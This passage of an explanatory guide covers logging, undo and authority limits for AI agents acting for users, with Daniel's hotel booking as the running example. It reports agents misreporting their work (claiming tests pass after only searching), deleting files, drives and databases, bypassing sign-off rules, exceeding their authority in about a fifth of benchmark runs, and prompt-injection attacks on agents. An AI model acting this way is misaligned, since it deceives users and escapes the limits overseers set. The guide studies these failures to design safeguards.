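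Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims about them in its final message. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some of this omission is harmless, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. Claims that the log doesn't support are a bigger problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another said it had pushed changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such step. The further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work it had done.

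Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how many claims were false, because the model they used to check claims agreed poorly with a human coder. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people check 435 reports from the same collection of sessions, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

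*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

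*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, counts 679 cases, about 10% of the total, in which an agent misreported what it had done. In a related complaint, the agent misstated whether it could send email.

None of these studies measured agents that write to hotels or pay bills. Moving a booking takes fewer steps than rewriting a program, so the agent has less to misreport. But its report is harder to check, because Daniel would have to ring the hotel, whereas a developer can just rerun the tests.

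A log also makes it possible to check reports automatically. Yang and colleagues built a detector that splits a report into claims and compares each with the log of what came before. It achieved a macro-F1 score of 93% on 419 reports. This measure gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

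### What an entry should contain

Here is what a useful log might look like for Daniel's request to move his hotel booking.

| Time | Instruction relied on | Data read | Words sent | Action | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | "Move my hotel booking back a week" | Mailbox | None | Search for "hotel confirmation" | Found booking for 12–14 June, $340 paid | Standing permission to read mail |
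| 09:03 | Same | Booking; profile line "gold member" | "Could Daniel move to 19–21 June? He is a gold member." | Email to hotel | Delivered | Standing permission to write to hotels |
| 09:41 | Same | Hotel's offer of the member rate, $372 | "Daniel accepts $372 for 19–21 June." | Email to hotel | Delivered; hotel confirmed at 09:44 | Standing permission for changes under $50 |
| 09:47 | Same | Hotel's payment link | None | Pay $32 by card | Accepted, with receipt number | Daniel approved $32 to this hotel at 09:46 |

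*Right to History* (2026) gives three purposes for such a record: knowing what happened, proving it to others, and checking that the agent stayed within its limits. The words and results serve the first purpose, and the approvals are essential for the third. The data column helps Daniel find the cause of a mistake. For example, if he is not a gold member, the second row shows him that the agent took the claim from his profile and did not make it up.

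*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends similar fields and adds the outcome of each policy check, including the rule that the software applied. A log with that field would also show Daniel the payments that the harness refused. Several refusals in a row could mean that somebody had tampered with the agent's instructions.

The instruction column needs some caution because the harness can record which request was in force and which data it gave the model, but not which of them led the model to write a particular sentence. The log should mark any reason the model generates as the model's explanation.

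Approvals are easy to record badly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the server that issues permissions has no approval naming that recipient and that document, so the click doesn't count under the firm's policy. By the same reasoning, "Daniel approved" is a much weaker entry than "Daniel approved $32 to this hotel". Even the second entry doesn't show whether he understood what he was approving or, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out, whether a person had a usable chance to intervene. Recording when the request appeared on Daniel's screen and when he answered would help show whether he had that chance.

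### Who writes the log

The harness should write the log because it carries out every tool call and can record each one regardless of the model's later account. A log kept by the model would be another self-report, with the same gaps, and a hostile email could instruct the model to leave something out.

Software can make later changes to the log detectable with a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

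- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose somebody changes the payment in entry 2 from $32 to $320. Anyone who recomputes h₂ and h₃ will find that neither matches the stored hash. The forger could also recalculate h₂ and every later hash, so somebody else should hold a copy of the latest one, called a checkpoint. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the entries, but only if the agent cannot use the secret key that produces it.

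Neither technique can detect an event that never entered the log. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it sends the same two plus an unapproved third, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical and every signature is valid, so nobody can establish from the log alone that all the emails were approved. One unapproved email in an independent record would disprove that they all were, provided the record of approvals is complete.

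The same problem can affect a log written by the harness, since the provider usually controls the harness. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Zhao therefore recommends having a system the agent doesn't control, such as a mail gateway, write a second log, and regularly comparing the two.

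Daniel already has two such records. His mail service keeps a sent folder, and his bank lists card payments. If the sent folder holds three messages to the hotel and the agent's log lists two, he knows to look further. The comparison is less reliable if the agent can delete mail, so permission to delete should be separate from permission to send.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Payments need records that the user, the merchant and the bank will all accept. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to provide them. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. A receipt for each mandate records whether the recipient accepted it.

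Suppose Daniel wants a certain suitcase if its price falls below $100, and doesn't want to watch for the sale himself. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats the task back to Daniel. He approves the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model behind it, and confirms his identity, perhaps with a fingerprint.
2. His approval creates "open" mandates, which contain the conditions and the agent's public key. The specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
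3. When the price drops, the merchant signs a checkout listing the suitcase and its price. The agent signs "closed" mandates, which a hash ties to that exact checkout.
4. The merchant checks the purchase against Daniel's conditions. The company that supplies the payment details separately checks the payment.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts.

If Daniel is present, he can skip the open mandates and approve the final checkout himself.

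In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates, checkout and receipts match. If they do, the records show the conditions of the purchase and what each company received. A merchant that charged $140 could not claim that Daniel's limit allowed it. But the specification also accepts signatures from agent providers on a trusted list instead of the user's own. In that case, proving that Daniel agreed depends partly on trusting the provider's screen.

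Matching records don't settle every case in which an agent buys something the user didn't want. Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

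AP2 would help if the user had signed no mandate, because a merchant following the protocol should refuse the order. It would help much less if the user had approved an open mandate for shirts under $30 that morning and then changed their mind in the chat. The purchase would meet every condition and every signature would be valid, but the mandates can prove only that the purchase matched what the user had signed. The message "do not buy it" would stay with the provider, partly because AP2 is designed to keep users' prompts private from the other companies.

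Luitel suggests that the provider keep the original request next to the structured limits the user approved, so that an investigator can see whether something went wrong when the request was translated into limits. A shared reference number would link all the companies' records of the task. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies.

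AP2 also does not cover dispute resolution or the storage and retrieval of records. Other rules determine who bears the loss. For example, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), US laws limit a consumer's liability if the consumer gives the bank adequate notice.

### Correcting a false statement

That evening Daniel reads the log and notices the line "He is a gold member." His membership lapsed last year. The hotel offered him the member rate because the agent made a false statement in his name, so he has to correct it with the clerk and stop the agent from repeating it.

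He should write to the clerk himself, quote the sentence, say that it was wrong and ask what the rate is without membership. If he only apologizes for "an error by my assistant", the clerk won't know whether the dates were also wrong. He should make the correction even though he may lose the discount, because once he knows the statement is false, he is as responsible for it as the agent is.

The log shows that the claim came from a line in Daniel's profile. Deleting the line may not be enough, because the email from 09:03 is still in his mailbox. The next time the agent searches for hotel correspondence, it could read its own false statement and treat it as evidence. Replacing the line with "Gold membership ended last year; do not claim it." would be safer. Daniel should also search the log for other messages that used the old line, because another hotel may have received the same claim.

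The original entry should stay in the log, with the correction added as a new entry. If Daniel overwrote it, his record would no longer match the email the clerk received, and the hash chain would fail its check.

Corrections don't always last. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false description was removed, but it returned after three days.

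A discarded statement can also continue to affect a model's output after it is removed from the conversation. To avoid repeating work, a model's server may keep intermediate calculations from text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Clearing and rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. The risk is probably greatest in long sessions that reuse these calculations, and users can't check for it.

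Carol's position is harder than Daniel's because several people may have heard her stand-in. Bai and colleagues found that people in the meeting took the stand-in's replies as genuine input from the absent person. If the stand-in said Carol needed only one bench, Alice may already have given the other away. Carol's correction should go to everyone who attended and ask what they decided because of the remark.

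Even simple corrections take time. Yang and colleagues traced cases in which a user challenged a coding agent's false claim. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting the user's reading and thinking time.

### Canceling, restoring and compensating

Telling the clerk the truth doesn't reverse a payment. Daniel might deal with the action itself by canceling it, restoring what was there before, or compensating for it. *"Canceled" Doesn't Mean It Didn't Happen* (Bartak, 2026), an article from a software company, distinguishes these options because a product that calls them all "undo" can mislead its users.

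Canceling prevents an action from taking effect, as when Daniel deletes an email during the minute the harness holds it before sending. Restoring brings back an earlier state, such as yesterday's version of a document. Compensating leaves the original action in place and adds another to offset it, such as a refund. Stopping the agent prevents further steps but does not cancel, reverse or offset the steps it has already finished.

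| Action | Can the user cancel it? | Can the user restore the earlier state? | Can the user compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email waiting in the outbox | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Delivered email | No | No | Partly, with a correction |
| Edit to a document with version history | Only before it saves | Yes, unless others have edited it since | Rarely needed |
| Card payment | Sometimes, while pending | No | Yes, with a refund |
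| Canceled hotel booking | No | Only if the room is still free | Often, with another room |
| Private fact told to a stranger | No | No | No |
| Permanent deletion of the only copy | No | No | No |

Someone might pay compensation for either of the last two, but that wouldn't make the fact private again or bring back the file. Wang and colleagues describe another loss that the user couldn't repair. An agent testing what it could do with a booking service removed another member from a waitlist, then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user.

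If Bob has edited a shared document since the agent's mistake, restoring yesterday's version erases his work. Bartak recommends that the software check the document's version at the moment it writes. Bartak also warns about uncertain results. If the connection drops just as the agent sends a message, the log should record "delivery uncertain", and the harness should check with the mail service before trying again. Automatically retrying a payment could charge Daniel twice.

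Whether an action can be undone depends largely on choices made before it. The harness can save a copy of a file before each edit. When the model issues a delete command, the harness can move the files to the trash, since an undo button can't restore files that were permanently deleted.

### The family photographs and the erased drive

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the folder held more than 15,000 photographs.

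Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, quotes a screenshot in which the agent then wrote that its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate empty folder, and had removed the "photos" directory. The photographs were not in the trash because the command bypassed it. Davidov called Apple support, learned that iCloud could restore an earlier backup, and recovered the photographs that way. Wang and colleagues mention only the folder's disappearance, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* includes the recovery. The story depends on Davidov's account and screenshots.

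In this case the agent's report was accurate and prompt, but it couldn't restore the deleted files. The weak point was the approval, because Davidov approved a request that described some files and the command deleted others. A request that showed the folder's name and the number of files in it would have given him a reason to refuse.

The second case ended worse. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that Tassos M, a Greek photographer and graphic designer, was using Google's Antigravity coding agent to build a program for sorting pictures. While trying to clear the project's cache of temporary files, the agent ran a delete command on his whole D: drive. He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* gives the command as "rmdir /s /q d:\", which deletes everything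 on the drive without asking for confirmation. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and his attempts to recover the files largely failed, but he had copied most of them to another drive. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

A copy outside the folder or drive that the agent erased saved the files in both cases. A backup gives much less protection if the agent can delete it too, as happened at the company that lost its database and backups in nine seconds.

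Users also shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible. In an earlier incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database. According to The Register, the customer got a message from Replit's platform that the database couldn't be restored, but then restored it with a rollback.

### Research on undoing an agent's actions

The simplest way to undo a mistake is to rewind the conversation to before it happened, but this removes the text and leaves the files as they are. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that saving the system's state after each turn that changed files or running programs made it possible to restore them where rewinding the chat had failed. It also cites work in which holding external actions in a staging area for checks reduced irreversible mistakes. The staging area helps because it gives more time to cancel an action.

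*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its surroundings together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that such a memory can cause errors, because a note such as "the file is saved" may be false once the system has gone back to an earlier state. The paper's method therefore keeps reusable lessons and separates them from statements about the abandoned attempt.

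Restoring a snapshot of local files can't undo a change on a remote system, such as a hotel booking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change, which for a new booking might be a cancellation. To return the agent to an earlier point, Planarian restores the files and runs the recorded actions. Experiments support this approach, but it works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds, which for Daniel would depend on the hotel's cancellation terms. Restoring can also lead to duplicate orders, because the agent may then write a slightly different version of its earlier request and the server may treat it as new.

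No one knows how often any of these measures would rescue a user. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found 27 that dealt with rollback, but none of them measured how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost or what resources it required.

Public descriptions of agents also cover recording far more often than repair. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 papers and other documents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, two clearly described recovery, and one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and some developers may have repair tools they don't describe. Still, users shouldn't assume that an agent can undo its actions just because it logs them.

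### The counterpart's words in the log

A log good enough to use for correcting Carol's stand-in also records what Alice and Bob said, when they said it and perhaps their voices. They didn't choose the agent or the company that stores its records. The hotel clerk is in a similar position, but the clerk's email would have been in Daniel's mailbox anyway, while a spoken remark about a colleague would normally have been forgotten.

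In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, which makes an AI meeting assistant, in federal court in California. Brewer, who had no Otter account, alleged that the assistant had recorded him on a call without his consent and that Otter used such recordings to train its models. According to the complaint, Otter left it to account holders to get permission from everyone else. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, so Carol's permission would not cover Alice and Bob.

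Giving notice is the easiest response. The stand-in can say at the start that it keeps a transcript, who can read it and for how long. But notice alone doesn't give people a choice. Bob may not want to hold up a meeting by objecting, and a clerk can hardly refuse to answer a customer. Real consent would require an alternative, such as a stand-in that records only its own words. Carol could then check what it said on her behalf, but she might not know what question it was answering.

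Redaction removes names, card numbers and other sensitive details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends it for the inputs to tools, because a complete log can contain enough personal data to make it a valuable target for thieves. But redaction also removes evidence. If the software removes the clerk's name, Daniel may not know whom to contact with his correction.

A more drastic form stores hashes in place of the content. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a signed log that records the agent, model, time and tool, but only a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. An auditor who has the original email can check that it matches the hash, and the log doesn't reveal the text. But Daniel could not have found "gold member" in such a log. A plain hash also gives little protection to predictable data, because someone could hash every amount from $1 to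 $1,000 and see which one matches.

Deleting logs after a short time limits the damage from a leak but leaves less time to find mistakes. A wrong charge, for example, may not appear until the next card statement. To allow more time, the harness could delete the message text after a few weeks and keep the times, actions, amounts and approvals for longer. If the hash chain covers hashes of the messages rather than the messages themselves, it can still be verified after the text is deleted.

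Local storage keeps the log on the user's own device, so the provider has no lasting archive to lose or reuse, though its model may have processed everything during the task. Daniel could also lose the log with his laptop, and in a dispute the hotel would have good reason to distrust it because he could have edited it beforehand. A checkpoint left with a third party would make later edits detectable without revealing any messages.

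None of these measures gives counterparts access to the record, though they may need it as much as the user does. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected people may need to see only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organization responsible and a way to get it corrected. For the hotel clerk, a link at the bottom of the agent's email could provide this. Even before Daniel opens his log, the clerk could then report that the hotel has no record of his membership.

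## Boundaries set before the agent starts

A boundary is a limit on an agent's speech or actions that the user or provider sets before the agent starts work. Daniel's request to move his hotel booking back a week is a goal. His wish for a quiet room is a preference, which the agent may give up if only noisy rooms are left. "Spend no more than $50" is a boundary because it holds even when $51 would get him the room. An access permission determines which accounts and tools the agent can use. The agent needs access to Daniel's card to pay the hotel, but that access would also let it spend $500.

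An agent can cross a boundary without doing obvious damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent sends her suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. It has the access to do both, and the deleted messages are only promotions, but she asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

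Ordinary software can check some kinds of boundary much more easily than others.

| Kind of boundary | Example | Can ordinary software check it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | "Spend no more than $50" | Yes, if every payment goes through it |
| Recipients | "Write only to the hotel" | Yes, by comparing addresses |
| Time | "Stop acting for me after Friday" | Yes |
| Actions | "Never permanently delete a file" | Usually, though a program can delete files in many ways |
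| Information | "Don't give anyone my passport number" | Only if it tracks where the number goes |
| Topics | "Discuss only the three agenda items" | No, because someone has to interpret the words |
| Commitments | "Do not agree to a deadline without asking me" | No, for the same reason |

### Allow, refuse or ask

A rule can make the harness allow an action, refuse it, or ask the user. Daniel's spending rule, as he worded it, uses only the first two outcomes. He could add the third by letting the agent spend up to $50 in total, having it ask him before spending more, and refusing anything that would take the total past $100. The deadline rule allows messages that don't agree to a deadline and asks the user about those that do.

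The approval request is how the harness asks. Suppose the hotel wants $72 and Daniel has set the three ranges above:

1. The model requests a card payment of $72.
2. Before running the payment tool, the harness compares the request with Daniel's rules and finds that it needs his approval.
3. The harness pauses the agent and shows Daniel the amount and the recipient.
4. Daniel allows this payment, allows similar payments from now on, or refuses.
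5. The harness either makes the payment or tells the model that Daniel refused, and the agent continues from there.

If Daniel doesn't answer, the harness should not make the payment. Otherwise his limit wouldn't apply whenever he was asleep. "Similar payments" also needs a definition, since he may be happy to pay this hotel again but not every hotel. And a refusal should cover other ways of reaching the same result, because an agent that can't pay by card might instead write to the hotel and accept the charge on arrival.

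The harness also needs a default for actions that no rule covers. Asking the user is the cautious default, but it can produce many requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people then stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Three places to enforce a rule

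A designer can put a rule in the model's instructions, give it to a second model that checks each action, or write it into the harness's code. The table compares these options for Daniel's spending rule and for a deadline rule that Carol gives the agent that answers her email.

| Place | "Spend no more than $50" | "Do not agree to a deadline without asking me" |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's instructions | The model has to keep track of the total and stop itself | The model has to notice that its reply would commit Carol |
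| Second model | The checker has to know the total and add correctly | The checker reads the reply together with the email it answers and judges whether they set a deadline |
| Code in the harness | The code adds each payment to the total and refuses any that would exceed $50 | The code can't recognize every agreement, but it can hold every reply until Carol approves it |

Text instructions are the easiest boundaries to write and can express any rule, but the model may give them too little weight. They can also drop out of the context during a long task, as appears to have happened in a case of deleted emails described in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

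A model can break a rule that it can still describe. In July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent still had permission to delete the database, so the freeze depended on the model obeying it. If the harness had withdrawn permission to change the database until the freeze ended, the delete command would have failed.

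### The written rules in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, relies heavily on written rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints its default files. They let the agent read files, search the web and check calendars freely, but tell it to ask before it sends an email, posts publicly or does anything else "that leaves the machine". Under the heading "Red Lines", they forbid it to run destructive commands without asking or to leak private data.

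Some of these rules are precise enough for code to enforce. For example, a harness can recognize an outgoing email and hold it for approval. Other rules leave nearly everything to the model's judgment. "Private things stay private" doesn't define which things are private, and "be careful in group chats" doesn't specify what the agent should do. The instruction to ask when in doubt doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong, such as when it is deleting the wrong folder. Another instruction, to try to work things out before asking, discourages the agent from asking.

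Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Each agent had about 400 sessions. To test the effect of operating rules, they gave two agents full autonomy and two limited autonomy. One agent in each pair kept its memory between sessions. The limited agents had instructions to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe, to prefer short replies, and to think carefully before joining new communities.

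| Agent's rules | Average words per post or comment | Communities used |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy, with memory | 89.0 | 8 |
| Full autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5 |
| Limited autonomy, with memory | 84.5 | 4 |
| Limited autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 11 |
| Default rules | 91.9 | 8 |

The limited agent without memory wrote the longest messages of the four agents and used the most communities. This seems to conflict with its instructions, but it doesn't prove that the agent broke them, because it may have considered each community carefully. Wilson and colleagues measured style and choice of topic, and did not check whether the agents obeyed their rules. They also had only one agent for each set of rules, so chance could explain much of the difference.

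Personality descriptions had a much larger effect. An agent told to speak rarely and precisely averaged 9 words, while one told to explain everything fully averaged 261. This shows that written instructions can change how an agent talks, but it is weak evidence that they will stop an agent from doing something.

Two written rules also conflicted in the experiment. All 13 agents had the default instruction to ask before posting publicly, but a separate file told them to comment on other agents' posts in every session. They commented, as the researchers wanted. The specific instruction arguably gave them permission, but that depended on the model's interpretation. If the rules were enforced in code, the designer would have to decide in advance which one takes priority.

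### A second model as the checker

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the classifier checks each tool request for potentially destructive actions before the harness runs it. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's own tests found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The classifier did much worse on ambiguous requests in a stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

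Anthropic has nevertheless made auto mode the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites the company's own research suggesting that the classifier leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval does. The research used sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from how little attention people pay to approval requests, so a careful person might still do better.

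For Carol's deadline rule, a second model has an advantage over simple code because it can read Alice's question along with the reply. It also doesn't have to finish the task, so it may flag a commitment that the first model treated as routine. But if it reads the same emails as the first model, the same planted instructions can mislead it.

### Why code can cap spending but not promises

A spending cap needs only arithmetic. If Daniel's agent has already spent S dollars and requests a new payment of a dollars, the harness makes the payment only if

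S + a ≤ 50.

Suppose the agent has paid the hotel $32 and now wants to spend $20 on an airport bus. Each payment is under $50, so a harness that checked them separately would allow both. With a running total, the harness blocks the second payment because it would bring the sum to $52. If the agent can make two payments at once, the harness has to reserve the money for the first before it checks the second.

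Daniel still has to decide what the $50 covers. It could apply to one task or a whole month, and it should include fees and currency conversion. The limit also works only if every payment passes through the check. If his card number is in an old email, the agent could type it into a web form, and the harness might not recognize the form as a payment. A bank limit on the card would apply to that purchase too.

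Limits outside the model can still fail if the agent runs with someone else's permissions. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. An agent therefore needs its own account with its own limits, rather than the permissions of the person who started it.

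A spending cap may be the wrong boundary even if it is perfectly enforced. Daniel's $50 cap would probably have allowed the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought without being asked, because a dozen normally costs much less. The rule "Ask before buying anything" would have covered that purchase, and code can enforce it equally well wherever it can recognize a purchase.

The deadline rule has no equivalent of the running total. Suppose Alice writes, "Can I have the floor plan by Friday?" A filter that looks for dates would stop "You'll have it by Friday", but it would miss "Sounds good", which accepts the same deadline. It would also stop "I'll ask Carol whether Friday works", which is what the rule requires the agent to do. Adding phrases to the filter wouldn't solve the problem, because "Sounds good" is a commitment only when it answers certain questions.

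Readers can also disagree about what an instruction allows. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. Two judges knew what it had sent, but the human judge thought the extra details exceeded the instruction, while the AI judge thought they were reasonable context.

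Code can enforce a broader rule in place of the one Carol wants. It can hold every reply to Alice until Carol approves it, or limit the agent to a few fixed replies such as "Carol will get back to you." Either rule would prevent an unapproved deadline, but Carol would have to approve many harmless messages or accept a much less useful agent. As a compromise, a second model could check each reply, and the harness could hold the ones it flags. Carol would get fewer approval requests, but some unapproved commitments would get through.

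An agent can also commit to spending money through what it writes. When Daniel's agent wrote that he accepted a rate of $372, it made a commitment before any money moved, and a cap on card payments would not have stopped it.

### Tracking private data with GAAP

A passport number is easier for software to follow than a promise, but an agent can copy it into a file or receive it back from an airline weeks later. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that tracks such data and asks the user before each new disclosure. If Daniel asked his agent to check him in for a flight, it would work like this:

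1. Daniel makes the request without typing any private data into it. GAAP keeps his data in a separate store, under names such as "passport number".
2. The model writes a plan that refers to the data by name. It doesn't see the number itself unless Daniel has agreed to share it with the model's provider.
3. GAAP runs the plan and attaches a label to each private item. Anything the plan produces from that item gets the same label.
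4. Before sending labeled data to anyone, GAAP looks for Daniel's earlier decision about that item and that recipient. It sends the data if he has allowed it and blocks the step if he has refused. If he has made no decision, it pauses and asks.
5. GAAP saves his answer for next time, unless he chose to allow the disclosure just once.

GAAP also keeps a log of what each outside party has received. If Daniel later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, the log shows that the airline has his passport number, so the confirmation may contain it. GAAP then checks whether the friend is allowed to receive the number. Without the log, Daniel would have to realize that the confirmation might reveal it.

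To work well, GAAP needs a short description of each connected service, stating who receives the data and what the service may send back. The description lets GAAP prompt Daniel about sharing a particular file with a particular address, when it might otherwise prompt him about sharing all his files with everyone the email service can reach. Someone has to write these descriptions correctly, and Stanley and colleagues hope an open-source community will.

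The researchers tested GAAP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks, trying seven attacks on each. The attacks tried to get the agent to reveal private data, for example through instructions planted in files. None succeeded against GAAP. All seven worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked against an agent whose actions a second model checked, and five against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the rules. The test is small and the researchers assembled it themselves, but GAAP's protection doesn't depend on how well a model recognizes an attack, so the test mainly checks that the software works as designed.

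On 157 tasks from two public benchmarks, GAAP's protection raised the average time per task from 28 seconds to 188 and the average model cost from about 18 cents to 51 cents (from $28.25 to $80.78 in total). GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent on one benchmark, but did about 10% worse on the other, where tasks more often took unexpected turns.

Some of these failures happened because GAAP's model writes instructions for later steps before it has the results of earlier ones. In one test, the plan included an instruction never to attempt a checkout twice. The shop then asked for a one-time code and a second attempt, and the agent gave up.

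GAAP also interrupts the user, with an average of 1.5 requests per task over 100 tasks. When it didn't save earlier answers, the average was 3.8. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saving answers would probably prevent fewer requests for someone with more varied tasks. Conseca averaged 0.2 requests per task, largely because its model often classified a disclosure as safe without consulting the user. Stanley and colleagues answered GAAP's requests themselves or with preset permissions, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully real users would answer.

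GAAP protects only the confidentiality of data. It would not stop an agent from deleting a file, overpaying a hotel or accepting a deadline, as long as no private data went to the wrong place. It also doesn't protect anything Daniel types directly into his request. Its saved decisions record the item and the recipient but not the purpose, so if he lets a hotel have his phone number for a booking, the agent can later give that hotel the number for a marketing survey.

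### What agents do when nobody states the limit

GAAP prompts the user when it finds no decision about a disclosure, but many agents must infer their limits from the user's request. Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, tested how well agents do this. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority and expanded them into 286 tasks covering ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

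For each task, the researchers recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the agent could read a forum to diagnose a programming error but had no authority to post from the user's account. The test software allowed the agent to take the forbidden action, but the agent didn't need it to finish the task. A simulated user answered questions and refused any forbidden action that the agent proposed, but never mentioned the limit unprompted.

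Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at both low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before acting), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged each run from its record. A person checked 100 of its judgments about authority and agreed with 97.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The last column of the table gives each model's lowest and highest rates across the harnesses and effort levels.

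| Model | Tasks completed | Exceeded authority, low effort | Exceeded authority, high effort | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 10.5–19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 15.7–21.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 16.8–21.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 19.2–26.6% |
| All four | 92.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 10.5–26.6% |

More reasoning improved GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior and worsened Claude Sonnet 5's, with almost no effect overall. Agents completed the task in 1,209 of the 1,315 runs in which they overstepped, so a user who looked only at the result could easily have missed the problem.

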